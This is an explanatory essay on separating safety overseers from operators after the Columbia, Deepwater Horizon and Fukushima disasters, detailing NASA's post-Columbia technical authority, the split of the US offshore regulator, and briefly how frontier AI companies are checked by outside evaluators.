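# Separating safety oversight from operators after disasters, and its counterparts in AI

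## Why safety checks are separated from operators

Safety assurance is the work of judging, with evidence, whether a system is safe enough to operate or release. For example, an engineer may decide whether a damaged spacecraft can survive re-entry, or an inspector may decide whether a drilling crew can continue. The operator is the organisation that runs the hazardous activity, such as a space programme, an oil company, a power utility or, more recently, a company that builds artificial intelligence. An overseer is any person or body that checks the operator's safety. Overseers may work in government, in private firms or within the operator itself.

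Safety overseers' position in an organisation largely determines who decides their pay and promotion and what they get to see. After several large accidents, investigators concluded that the people who judged safety had reported to the people who ran or promoted the activity, and reformers then separated the two. Three accidents since 2000 led to such reforms.

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. NASA's safety staff had to judge the Space Shuttle Program's flights but depended on the program for funding.

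On 20 April 2010 a blowout, an uncontrolled escape of oil and gas, wrecked the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico and killed eleven workers. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the federal agency that enforced offshore safety rules, also collected the government's revenue from drilling leases and royalties.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The agency that regulated the plant belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power.

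### How dependence bends a judgement

An overseer's judgement can go wrong even when the overseer is honest. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in its *Report Volume I* (2003), thought that cost and schedule pressures could influence NASA's safety deliberations "easily and unintentionally", and its account of the agency shows several ways this happens.

Operators can influence safety staff most directly through pay. NASA's field centres employed safety experts, and each programme "bought" their services from its own budget, so a programme's funding affected how much safety work it got. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that the programmes thereby sustained the livelihoods of the experts who were supposed to oversee them. An expert whose objection would be expensive to address had to raise it with the programme that paid for their work. The General Accounting Office,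 which audits federal agencies for Congress, had criticised the same arrangement in 1990, but NASA still had not centralised the funding by Columbia's final flight.

Promotion incentives weaken safety oversight gradually. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety careers had lost prestige inside NASA, which gives ambitious engineers a reason to work elsewhere. Lines of authority also overlapped. One division chief at the Johnson Space Center in Houston represented the centre, the shuttle programme and the headquarters safety office at the same time, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities in the review before each launch.

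Schedule pressure is another reason for the separation. A safety objection that delays a launch costs money immediately and visibly, while the accident it prevents never appears in anyone's accounts. Overseers who must meet the same launch date as the programme therefore have the same incentive to judge the safety evidence good enough.

Information may matter more than any of these. NASA's safety organisation could not run detailed analyses of its own, so it could either approve the programme's engineering or argue in a committee where, the Board wrote, "the other side almost always has more information". While Columbia was in orbit, engineers studying a foam strike on the wing wanted pictures of the damage, but the shuttle programme controlled that request and decided it did not need them.

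The Board acknowledged the advantage of hindsight, since it was writing after the crash, when everybody knew that the foam had been dangerous. It judged NASA's safety practice on the "shop floor" effective and found the damage in judgements that covered the whole system. One would expect dependence on operators to do its harm roughly there, because how much foam damage a wing can take is far more open to interpretation than whether a bolt is missing.

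### Capture and information asymmetry

Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. For example, an inspectorate might draft a rule that its own engineers believe would save lives, then drop it because the companies dislike the cost. It would still inspect and publish reports, but in dropping the rule it would be serving the companies. Capture is hard to prove from outside, since an agency may also drop a rule because the companies had the better argument.

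The MMS also had a conflict of interest that did not depend on capture by the industry. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the Oil Spill Commission, which President Obama appointed to investigate Deepwater Horizon, as writing that the agency had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation. The commission's co-chairman, Bob Graham, said this conflict had consistently put revenue ahead of safety, according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. A strict ban on gifts and job offers would not have removed that pressure, because it came from the agency's own duty to raise money.

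Information asymmetry means that the operator knows more about its system than the overseer does. Offshore wells supply a plain example. A kick is an unintended flow of fluid from the surrounding rock into the well. Most kicks come to nothing, but a crew that mishandles one can end up with a blowout. The Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016), named after the well that Deepwater Horizon was drilling, compares two sets of records from the years before the disaster. Transocean, the rig's owner, logged 7 kicks in North America in 2006 and 19 in 2009. The regulator's reporting rule covered losses of well control, which it defined as the point at which fluid had in essence already left the well, and the regulator recorded no more than eight of those a year in the whole Gulf of Mexico. So the driller could see its early warnings rising while the government held a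 handful of serious events, too few to show a trend. (The kick figures are raw counts, and a driller with more wells will log more kicks, so they do not prove that drilling had become more dangerous.)

An overseer can narrow this gap by asking operators for more information. Between 2000 and 2004, the British offshore regulator worked with companies and unions to collect data on gas leaks. Major releases fell by 33 per cent, while reports of minor ones rose by 50 per cent. The Chemical Safety Board relays the explanation that people had become more aware of the need to report. Better reporting depends on what the overseer may demand and whether it has the staff to read the responses, and changing whom the overseer answers to does not produce it.

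### Four forms of separation

Reformers have used four main arrangements to put distance between overseer and operator.

The mildest form of separation is a separate reporting line inside the operator. Safety staff remain employees but answer to someone other than the manager whose project they judge. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Executive Summary* (2003) recommended this for NASA in the form of an independent technical authority outside the programme's chain of command. It would set technical standards and grant or refuse waivers, which are permissions to proceed although a safety requirement is not met. Such overseers stay close to the work and can know it well, but they still share a chief executive with the people they check.

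When one government agency both promotes an activity and oversees its safety, the government can split the agency. One part keeps promoting the activity, for example by leasing oil blocks, and another takes over safety. The US Department of the Interior split the MMS this way after Deepwater Horizon. Congress had acted on a similar idea in 1977, when it created a new mine safety agency after a series of disasters because, according to the Chemical Safety Board, the old one had put revenue ahead of safety. Such splits may change less than they appear to. Carrigan argues in *Reform in Real Time*, a study of the offshore reorganisation, that dividing the agency's missions had little effect on how its staff dealt with one another.

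A legislature can go further and create a new independent commission outside the ministry that promotes the industry, with members whom ministers cannot readily instruct or dismiss. Japan did this in 2012 with its Nuclear Regulation Authority. Such a commission has the firmest legal footing of the four, but many of the reactor experts it needs have worked for the old regulator or for the industry.

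The remaining form is an outside private auditor, a firm or non-profit body that examines the operator's work and gives an opinion on it. The Columbia board admired one example, the Aerospace Corporation, which reviews rockets for the US Air Force from the design stage onward and issues a formal letter when it has verified that a vehicle is ready for launch. The board reported a failure probability of 2.9 per cent for launches under this system, against 14.6 per cent in the commercial sector, and credited the difference to Aerospace's work. That credit is generous, because the comparison makes no allowance for differences in rockets, budgets or payloads. Aerospace does work for the Air Force, which loses its satellite if the rocket fails, and not for the contractors who build the rocket. An auditor of AI companies might not have such a client.

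### A simple model

It helps to keep apart the different things that separation can change. The following model is this reference's own illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that a system has a dangerous flaw. The chance that somebody acts on the flaw before it does harm is

**d × r × a**

where *d* is the chance that the overseer finds the flaw, *r* is the chance that the overseer, having found it, reports it honestly, and *a* is the chance that an honest report changes the decision.

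Because the three numbers multiply, a high value for one cannot make up for a value near zero for another. For example, a skilled inspector whose boss dislikes bad news might have *d* = 0.8, *r* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.5. The product is 0.12, so about 12% of flaws get attention. Better instruments that raise *d* to 0.9 would increase the product to 0.135. Protecting the inspector's job, so that *r* rises to 0.4, would instead increase it to 0.16. In general, improving one factor raises the product by the size of the improvement times the other two factors. If equal improvements cost the same, the money is therefore best spent on the smallest factor.

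The failure behind an accident can come at different points in this chain. At the Macondo well, it came after the flaw had been found. Halliburton's own laboratory tests of the cement it supplied had repeatedly failed, according to *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the Oil Spill Commission's final report. Managers onshore still let the crews go ahead, apparently without first getting good results.

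The same chapter cites evidence on honest reporting from a survey of Deepwater Horizon's crew a few weeks before the explosion, in which 46 per cent felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The reviewers who ran the survey still rated the rig "relatively strong" on many core aspects of safety management, which suggests that a rig can get a respectable overall rating despite a low *r*.

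For *a*, the most direct tool is a veto. In 2002, the year before Columbia's loss, a task force working with the RAND Corporation, a research institute, proposed that an independent safety body should hold one of "three keys" to every shuttle launch. NASA and its main contractor would hold the other two, and no launch could go ahead without all three. The Columbia board considered the scheme imperfect but agreed that an independent safety function should have the authority to shut down launch preparations.

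The reforms affect different factors. NASA's technical authority is mainly meant to raise *a*, because a manager who wants a waiver must get it from someone outside the programme. It can also raise *r* if that person's pay no longer comes out of the programme's budget. Splitting the MMS was meant to raise *r* by moving safety staff out of an agency that collected royalties. The split did little for *d* on its own, and the Oil Spill Commission called for technical expertise as well as political autonomy. Japan's commission was meant to raise *r* through legal independence and *a* through its power to keep a reactor shut. An outside auditor can raise *r* if its fee does not depend on a favourable verdict, and *d* if the operator gives it enough access, but *a* stays low unless a law requires action on the auditor's findings or a customer or insurer acts on them.

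Separation can also lower *d*, since an overseer who moves out of the building loses some of the insider's knowledge. The move then helps only if *r* and *a* rise by more than *d* falls.

The model leaves out false alarms, so an overseer who stopped every launch would score perfectly. It also assumes a single overseer. Two overseers who each have a 0.3 chance of getting a flaw fixed would together have a 1 − (0.7 × 0.7) = 0.51 chance if their failures are independent. But if both work from the operator's data, they will tend to miss the same flaws, and the second will add much less.

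### Who checks frontier AI today

The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models and systems at a given time, do much of the safety checking themselves. A few third-party evaluators also test the models or examine the companies' safety practices. METR, for instance, measures how long a task a model can complete on its own, and Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour. Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute also run tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. When a company grants deeper access, it typically does so through a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. In the model, limited access lowers *d*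 and the company's influence over publication lowers *r*. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to have deep, secure access to non-public information. They grade audits on four levels of assurance and consider the upper two not yet feasible. Several of them work at METR, Apollo Research and other bodies that might do such auditing, so they have an interest in the remedy, but their description of current access is specific enough for the companies to dispute.

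## A separate technical authority inside NASA after Columbia

NASA had tried to give its safety staff some independence long before Columbia. After a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test of Apollo 1 in January 1967, Congress created an outside advisory panel and ordered safety offices at NASA headquarters and the human spaceflight centres, but the programmes continued to fund those offices. After the shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the presidential Rogers Commission asked for a safety office whose head would report to NASA's Administrator and have direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA opened an office that July, but its head could set policy and give advice without having direct authority over the safety staff at the field centres.

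The Rogers Commission had described NASA's old safety arrangement as "silent safety", whose staff lacked the money, people, independence and authority to be effective. Seventeen years later the Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find something much better, partly because NASA's briefings described an agency where any employee could halt an operation at the first sign of a problem. Safety staff sat in all three groups that dealt with the foam strike during Columbia's flight, including the management team that ran the mission, but they were largely silent.

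Speaking up would have meant arguing with the people who held nearly all the authority. The Shuttle Program controlled the schedule, cost, list of flights, safety, technical requirements and waivers to those requirements. Its manager was responsible for shuttle safety and had a safety staff of one. The headquarters safety office signed a certificate before each launch, but the safety review that kept headquarters informed had no official standing in the programme. At the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, the safety and quality staff worked inside the directorate that prepared the shuttles for flight.

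Outside reviewers did not reliably catch the problem. In 1996 NASA began handing shuttle operations to a single contractor, United Space Alliance, and moved from inspecting the work to monitoring it through reviews and metrics. It cut mandatory inspection points by more than half. The advisory panel that Congress had created after Apollo 1 reviewed the new contract that November and concluded that it had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another team warned that the safety organisation was not independent enough and that the wish to cut costs was eroding the programme's control of risk.

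The waiver records give some idea of what the programme had come to accept. NASA tracked 5,396 shuttle hazards, of which 4,222 were failures that would destroy the orbiter and kill the crew. It had granted waivers for 3,233 of those 4,222, or about 77 per cent. That share reflects the shuttle's design as much as NASA's discipline, because NASA issued a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a part. It is more damning that over 36 per cent of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

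### The Navy's example

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board looked for organisations that ran comparably dangerous machines with better safety records, and chose the Aerospace Corporation and two US Navy programmes. The first Navy programme, SUBSAFE, aims to stop submarines from flooding. The Navy started it two months after the submarine USS Thresher sank in 1963, and limited each boat's depth and manoeuvres until the boat had passed an independent recertification. A SUBSAFE programme manager who wants to depart from a requirement needs approval from both the organisation with final authority over technical requirements and the one that verifies compliance. The Navy grants few waivers, and budget pressure has little effect on the system.

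The other was Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the nuclear propulsion of the Navy's ships and had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its director serves for at least eight years, and so outlasts most of the people who might press for a different decision. When nobody offers a minority opinion, management must critically examine the issue itself. Naval Reactors makes its technical authority, the people who own the engineering requirements, responsible for safety, rather than a separate office that oversees them. The Board considered it crucial to separate the owners of the requirements from those responsible for cost and schedule.

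The Board's comparison could not show how much of the organisations' success came from having a separate technical authority. The Board picked organisations it already knew to be successful and found that all of them had one, but it did not look for organisations with separate authorities and bad records. The Navy programmes also differed from NASA in other ways. Since 1996, for instance, Naval Reactors had taught the lessons of the Challenger accident to more than 5,000 of its people, while NASA used none of its own accidents to train new engineers or future managers.

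### What the Board asked for

The Board considered two alternatives to restructuring. It thought better policies and procedures might improve the culture but had critical limits, and it rejected grounding the shuttle because it wanted human spaceflight to continue. It therefore recommended (R7.5-1) an independent Technical Engineering Authority with at least eight duties.

The authority's first two duties were to maintain technical standards for every part of the shuttle programme and to be the only body that could waive them. It would also study trends and risks at every level from the subsystem to the whole enterprise, own the systems in which engineers recorded possible failures and hazards, and carry out integrated hazard analysis, which examines how a fault in one part can harm another. By 2001 the programme no longer required integrated analysis from Boeing, the contractor that did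 the hazard work, and Boeing was analysing the shuttle one subsystem at a time. Foam that comes off the fuel tank and hits the wing is a hazard between subsystems. NASA did have a hazard report on debris, but the Board judged it useless for making decisions.

The authority would also decide which events counted as anomalies. That decision affected the trend data, because NASA's problem database included foam strikes only if someone had declared them in-flight anomalies. Two flights before Columbia's last, foam from the tank struck a booster rocket. Managers cleared the next flight by restating earlier assessments of foam loss. During Columbia's mission, the head of the management team asked to see that reasoning and called it "lousy" in an e-mail.

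The authority's remaining duties were to verify launch readiness independently and to approve the terms for recertifying the shuttle, which NASA had to do before flying it beyond 2010. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. A companion recommendation, R7.5-2, would give the headquarters safety office its own funding and direct command of all the shuttle's safety staff.

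R7.5-1 does not say who decides if the authority and the programme disagree about a launch. The authority verifies launch readiness, which is not the same as holding a veto. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations* also allowed the shuttle to fly again before the new bodies existed. NASA only had to prepare a detailed plan for the three organisational changes (the third was a stronger office for integrating the shuttle's parts) before returning to flight, and then report annually to Congress.

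### Warrant holders

NASA's first version, the independent Technical Authority, had no building and few staff of its own. The Administrator delegated authority over technical requirements to the Chief Engineer, a post NASA had abolished in 1986 when it created the safety office and had since revived. The Chief Engineer delegated parts of that authority to individual experts called technical warrant holders. Each warrant belonged to the person rather than the job.

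There were two kinds of warrant. System warrant holders were responsible for a vehicle or a large part of one, and the shuttle had three, for the orbiter, propulsion and ground operations. Discipline warrant holders were responsible for a branch of engineering across the agency. Both relied on "trusted agents", NASA engineers who gathered and analysed data for them. Warrant holders could not report to a programme or project manager. They and their helpers charged their warrant work to a headquarters fund, which addressed the Board's complaint about programmes paying for their own oversight.

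Under NASA's 2005 rules, if, for example, some of the orbiter's heat tiles did not meet a strength requirement before a launch, the request to fly anyway would go to the orbiter's system warrant holder. The holder would consult the discipline warrant holders for the relevant fields, check that someone had done the failure and hazard analysis, and weigh the technical alternatives, such as replacing the tiles. The system warrant holder would then approve or refuse the waiver. A programme manager who objected to a refusal could take the dispute to headquarters.

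The warrant holder's authority equalled the programme manager's only on questions of human safety. On everything else, the programme could still trade performance against cost and time. This limit may have mattered on the first two flights after Columbia, STS-114 and STS-121, because NASA planned to shelter the crew of a shuttle too damaged to return safely aboard the International Space Station until a rescue. A manager could therefore argue that foam threatened the vehicle more than the crew, which would put the risk partly outside the warrant holder's authority.

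NASA gave the warrant holders less authority than the Board had recommended. They owned standards and approved waivers, but they were to ensure that others did hazard analysis rather than do it themselves. They gave their position on technical requirements to the reviews that verified launch readiness. NASA's list of their duties did not include deciding what counted as an anomaly, even though managers' handling of that question had helped to hide the foam problem.

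### The Task Group's verdict and its critics

NASA's Administrator set up an outside panel in July 2003 to judge whether the agency had carried out the 15 recommendations that the Board wanted completed before the next flight. The panel, the Return to Flight Task Group (2005), concluded that NASA had fully met the intent of 12. On the other three, NASA had not stopped the tank from shedding dangerous debris, hardened the orbiter enough to withstand it, or developed a repair method that a crew could rely on.

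The Task Group passed the organisational plan. It approved of the warrant system because it moved technical requirements out of the programme's direct control, but it called the actual changes "mixed" and noted that the authority still faced opposition inside NASA and might or might not be strong enough to overcome it. NASA had openly declined to follow R7.5-2 because it disagreed that the field centres' safety offices should report directly to headquarters, and the Task Group had some sympathy with that position. The Task Group also decided that organisational culture, which the Board had blamed as much as the foam, was not a return-to-flight issue, since the Board had made no specific recommendation about it.

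Seven of the panel's 26 members thought this scorecard was too flattering (the count is from Harwood (2005), *Task group panelists blast space shuttle management*). In an annex to the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, these members (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005) described habits they had seen repeatedly during the two years of work. They acknowledged that they had the benefit of hindsight, that the improvements were real, and that their observations went beyond the panel's formal task. But they supported their account with examples, and they wrote it before the first return flight in July 2005, so the flight's outcome did not influence it.

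Crippen and colleagues' most useful examples concern waivers. Critics had so often faulted the programme for having too many that its staff had become reluctant to ask for more and looked for alternatives. When reviews of the redesigned fuel tank found many unfinished items, the tank project listed them in a "Verification Limitations Document" and explained that this would remove the need for waivers. In another case, the programme's top-level rules forbade any debris that would endanger the crew or vehicle. NASA added a more specific rule that limited the impact energy of tank debris to 1,500 foot-pounds, and modified tanks to meet it. Tests then showed that the panels on the wing's leading edge could not reliably survive impacts that large. Somebody proposed a permanent waiver for the tank. When that proved controversial, another proposal was to write an "exception" into the top-level rule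 so that nobody would need a waiver. Crippen and colleagues did not know which proposal had won, because the board that decided published no minutes.

Any system built around waivers has this weakness, because the authority's power begins only when somebody asks for a waiver, and a programme can avoid asking by rewriting the requirement or filing the shortfall under another name. R7.5-1 was meant to prevent this by giving the authority control of the standards as well, but in practice the terms were loose enough that it was still possible. When the programme tried to sort out its terms at the readiness review for the first flight, its documents turned out to contain 11 definitions of "waiver", 7 of "deviation" and 5 of "exception".

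Risk estimates could shift in the same way. Engineers divided the impact that the orbiter could withstand by the impact it was likely to receive from debris. A ratio of 1 meant that it would just survive. In February 2005 the programme calculated these ratios using worst-case values for both quantities, and nearly all came out below 1. The next day its managers told a senior council that they would use best estimates in such cases. This was defensible, because the worst-case models already included a safety factor of 1.4 and everybody agreed that the worst cases were unlikely to coincide. Under the new rule, the programme would rate a danger as "remote" if the ratio was above 1.5 and "infrequent" if it was below. Foam at one joint on the tank scored 1.1, but some participants still wanted to call the danger remote. Management then announced, in the middle of the review, that 1.5 was only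 a guideline. When panel members asked whether the tank would change once the final results arrived, somebody answered, "we're changing the models so we don't have to change the tank".

The independent checks NASA had created did not stop any of this quickly. Besides the warrant holders, NASA had an Engineering and Safety Center, which could draw on experts from across the agency. Ralph Roe of that centre formally asked for a pause to evaluate the debris models, and according to Crippen and colleagues the programme ignored him. The centre later carried out limited reviews. So the independent centre got an objection on the record, which safety staff had not managed during Columbia's flight, but nobody was obliged to act on it.

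### How an authority wears away

In *Modeling, analyzing, and engineering safety culture*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2005) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how the new authority might fail. They did the work for NASA's Chief Engineer, who headed the system they were assessing. They hypothesised that engineers can model and design a safety culture much as they do a physical system. They used system dynamics, which describes an organisation as quantities that build up or drain away, such as experienced staff, money or trust, and the feedback loops that connect them. A computer then simulates how these change over time. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues applied the method to the factors behind the Columbia accident as well as to the risks of the new authority.

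The method is useful because it can represent slow decay, which an ordinary list of possible failures tends to miss. As a crude example with an invented rate, suppose that after an accident NASA gives an authority all the staff it needs, and that in every quiet year somebody cuts 10 per cent of those who remain. After *n* quiet years the authority has 0.9ⁿ of its original staff, which is about 48 per cent after seven years and 17 per cent after 17 years, the time between Challenger and Columbia. No single cut looks reckless, and the better the authority does its job, the longer the quiet lasts and the harder it becomes to defend the budget. A fuller model would add feedback loops that push the other way, such as the support an authority wins when it publicly catches a serious fault.

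NASA's history fits this pattern fairly well. A small reliability office from the early 1960s had disappeared from its organisation charts by 1963, and the arrangements made after Apollo 1 and Challenger were both weak by the time of the next accident. Still, three fatal accidents are very little data for testing a model of an organisation's culture, and the results depend heavily on how strong the modellers assume each loop to be. The method is better suited to showing what NASA should monitor, such as the number and seniority of warrant holders, than to predicting when the authority will fail.

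### The 2006 redirection

The warrant system did not last long enough to decay in that way. Michael Griffin, who became Administrator in the spring of 2005, redirected it within about a year. He had shown how he thought such disputes should end when he stepped into one himself in his first weeks in the job. Ice could form on part of the tank's liquid oxygen line and break off during launch, and the programme had decided against fitting heaters there on the first two tanks. According to Crippen and colleagues, Griffin had to intervene in a technical review before managers would treat the ice as potentially critical debris. He then pushed the launch back to July so workers could install a heater. Crippen and colleagues thought that without him the shuttle might well have flown with a danger that was known but not acknowledged.

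In early 2006 NASA began to replace the warrant holders with technical authority inside its existing engineering organisations. Each field centre's engineering directorate would own the requirements for its disciplines, and authority would run through the directorate's normal chain of command and a chief engineer assigned to each project. The safety offices received similar authority over their own requirements, such as those for reliability and software assurance, and could waive them. NASA also planned to appoint Technical Fellows, senior experts who would each look after a discipline across the agency but would not exercise technical authority.

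NASA gave several reasons for the change. Responsibility for a requirement would move from one individual to the organisation that knew the subject, and the engineers who did the work would have no doubt that its safety was their job. NASA also believed that it lacked technical depth more broadly and that well-paid expert posts would help. These reasons have some merit. A warrant holder with a network of borrowed helpers could become one more outsider arguing against a programme that had far better information. Naval Reactors, which the Board had admired, also kept responsibility for safety with the engineers who owned the requirements.

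The Board had objected to a safety chief who assessed his own activities, yet the new arrangement asked engineers to hold authority over projects they were working on. Whether they can do so depends a good deal on who decides their pay and their next job. Griffin therefore kept the two lines of command separate. He told NASA's executives in an April 2006 e-mail that engineers would report through the directors of the field centres and programme managers through their own chain, with both chains ending at the Administrator. Before a flight, the technical authority would certify that the requirements were good enough for safe operation. The programme manager would certify that the programme had met them, and the safety organisation would certify that the manager had complied.

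In a second e-mail, in May, Griffin told staff at the centres that they did not own all requirements, as some had come to believe, and that they did not decide what a mission should achieve. They could argue their case when they thought a programme was making a bad technical trade, and managers should listen. The programme would still make the final decision unless the Administrator's office overruled it, which he expected to be "a big deal".

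The arrangement therefore gives the Administrator the last word on any serious dispute, much as a chief executive has when an AI company's safety office objects to a release. The Administrator also answers to the White House and Congress for NASA's schedule and budget. Griffin described the three certificates both as prerequisites for flight and as inputs that gave the Administrator confidence, so it was unclear whether an Administrator could launch without one of them. In April 2005 the Administrator used this authority to delay a launch that the programme wanted, but a different Administrator, or the same one under a tighter schedule, could use it to go ahead with a launch.

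## Splitting the US offshore oil regulator after Deepwater Horizon

NASA's reforms kept the operator and its overseers in one agency. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the US Department of the Interior split its offshore regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), into three bodies. In July 2026, the department merged two of them back together.

MMS was itself created by a reform in 1982. Before then, two Interior bureaus shared the offshore work. The Bureau of Land Management sold leases, and the US Geological Survey supervised them and collected the royalties companies owed on oil and gas. An independent panel accused the Survey of costing the government hundreds of millions of dollars a year, partly because it could not stop companies from removing oil without declaring it. The House Appropriations Committee blamed the split between the bureaus for "neglect, duplication, and turf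 wars". James Watt, then Secretary of the Interior, gave offshore leasing, offshore safety and the collection of all royalties to the new agency. According to Carrigan, most commentators who had doubts about the merger only questioned why Watt had not merged more.

The offshore division of MMS both promoted drilling and oversaw its safety. Working mainly from Louisiana, it did everything from estimating where the oil lay to leasing the seabed and inspecting the rigs. The agency's revenue staff, mostly tax and business professionals, worked separately in Colorado.

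### What the commission found

The Oil Spill Commission thought this mixture of duties had inevitably confused the agency's goals. A 1978 law required the regulator to promote the "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore oil and to protect people and the environment, but MMS had little guidance on how to balance the two. Politicians wanted lease revenue and companies wanted faster permits, and over the years their pressure pushed MMS towards development.

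The commission gave examples of rules MMS had failed to pass. Under several administrations, MMS tried to require companies to manage all their activities, including contractors' work, under a documented safety management system. The industry objected, and MMS adopted the requirement only after the disaster. MMS also proposed collecting more data on offshore incidents, but dropped the idea when the White House budget office agreed with the industry that it would cost too much.

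The missing data made it harder to judge how safe the industry was. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked in US waters was more than four times the European rate, according to Weaver. Yet the United States had the lowest reported injury rate among its peers. The commission inferred that companies were failing to report many injuries, which is plausible because a death is much harder to leave out of the records than an injury.

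MMS also lacked people and money. The Center for Public Integrity (2018) reported that the agency had fewer than 60 inspectors for more than 3,000 offshore facilities. Its budget for leasing, environmental and regulatory work had stagnated or shrunk for 20 years while deepwater production boomed. The commission wanted Interior to pay engineers and inspectors on scales like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. In 2013 Interior announced an Ocean Energy Safety Institute at Texas A&M University, partly to train its own staff in the latest offshore technology.

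A regulator short of expertise tends to borrow its standards from the industry. Even the safety management rule that followed the disaster required companies to adopt a practice that the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, had already recommended to its members. Industry standards can be good, since the companies know the equipment best, but a regulator with few experts cannot easily tell where a standard is too weak. The commission wanted an independent engineering consultant to compare the US rules with the strictest ones abroad.

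The best-known scandal at MMS took place in a small revenue programme that took royalties in oil and gas instead of cash, not in the division that inspected rigs. In 2008 Interior's inspector general reported that employees in the programme had accepted gifts from oil companies and that two had had sexual relationships with industry contacts. The Ecological Society of America reported that Elizabeth Birnbaum, who led MMS when the rig exploded, pointed out that many regulators lived in the same communities as the people they regulated, which might bring inspectors too close to the industry. She suggested rotating inspectors regularly, which an agency can do without being split.

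### From one agency to three

In May 2010, about a month after the explosion and while oil was still flowing into the Gulf, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar signed Order 3299. He said that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had "three distinct and conflicting missions" that Interior had to divide (quoted in *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster*, The Regulatory Review, 2011).

Carrying out the order took much longer. In June 2010 Interior renamed MMS the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE), which temporarily held the functions not yet separated. That October the revenue division became the Office of Natural Resources Revenue (ONRR) and moved under a different assistant secretary. This step was easy because, according to Salazar's plan, the division could transfer "largely intact".

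Leasing and safety were harder to separate. A task force counted 49 points at which one side depended on information or decisions from the other. In October 2011 BOEMRE was split into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which handled leasing and environmental reviews, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which inspected facilities and enforced the rules.

| Task | 1982 to mid-2010 | October 2010 to September 2011 | October 2011 to July 2026 | Since July 2026 |
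|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leasing | MMS | BOEMRE | BOEM | Marine Minerals Administration |
| Safety | MMS | BOEMRE | BSEE | Marine Minerals Administration |
| Revenue | MMS | ONRR | ONRR | ONRR |

The new structure came with more money. Congress approved $29 million in emergency funds within weeks of the blowout. In September 2010 the Obama administration asked for another $91 million for the following year, including $25 million from higher inspection fees.

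### What Interior left out

The Oil Spill Commission reported in January 2011, when the split was half finished. It called Salazar's plan a significant improvement but did not think it would shield safety staff from pressure to raise production and revenue. The commission recommended an independent safety agency with its own legal powers, kept inside Interior so that it could coordinate with the leasing office. The President would appoint a director with an engineering or technical background for a term of five or six years, subject to Senate confirmation. Industry fees would fund the agency.

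The fixed term mattered because a Secretary of the Interior can otherwise replace a director who refuses too many permits. A term of five or six years would also outlast the presidential term in which it began. The commission asked Interior to make what changes it could by order, and Congress to make them permanent. The House had passed a bill in July 2010 to write the three-way division into law, but neither that bill nor any later one was enacted. BSEE therefore existed by a secretary's order, and another secretary could undo the split the same way. Its director had no fixed term, and the bureau answered to the same assistant secretary as BOEM.

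The commission also recommended that the industry set up a private safety institute to audit companies and share lessons from accidents, and insisted that it stay separate from the American Petroleum Institute or any other lobby. In 2011 the industry created a Center for Offshore Safety, but placed it within the American Petroleum Institute.

### How much changed

In July 2012, nine months after the split, the Government Accountability Office (GAO, formerly the General Accounting Office) reported that Interior officials had said the reorganisation would not significantly change the work. BOEM and BSEE still shared a computer system and a New Orleans office. One senior official said that the split would not "put up a wall" and that staff could walk down the hall to settle problems with colleagues in the other bureau.

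That was sensible administration, but it also meant that safety staff still worked closely with the people responsible for leasing the seabed. This closeness helps when an engineer needs geological data quickly, but it brings back the problem the split was meant to remove if an inspector hears that a refusal would embarrass the leasing office. The GAO's report came too early to show which kind of conversation was more common.

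Interior tightened its safety rules considerably, but much of this happened before BSEE existed. BOEMRE issued both of the main new rules in October 2010, a year before leasing and safety were split into separate agencies. One set stricter requirements for well design and for testing blowout preventers, the stacks of valves meant to seal a well in an emergency. The other required the safety management systems that the industry had resisted for years. It is hard to credit the split for these rules, which the disaster had made politically possible.

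BSEE extended these rules in 2013, when it gave every offshore worker the authority to stop dangerous work and required independent, accredited auditors to examine the companies' safety management systems. In 2016 it issued a broader well control rule, under which BSEE-approved organisations would verify blowout preventers. The first Trump administration revised that rule in 2019 to let operators use qualified independent firms without BSEE's approval. This revision did not require any reorganisation, because BSEE answered to an interior secretary who wanted lighter rules.

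In 2016 the GAO reported that BSEE's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in how the bureau investigated incidents, checked environmental compliance and enforced its rules. The split had given safety its own director and budget, but it did not supply the procedures and skills needed to fix these weaknesses.

The Interior Department reported about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures in 2025, roughly nine for each of the nearly 1,300 offshore structures it oversaw. This suggests that inspectors visited often, but it doesn't show how many problems they found or whether they understood the equipment well enough to find them.

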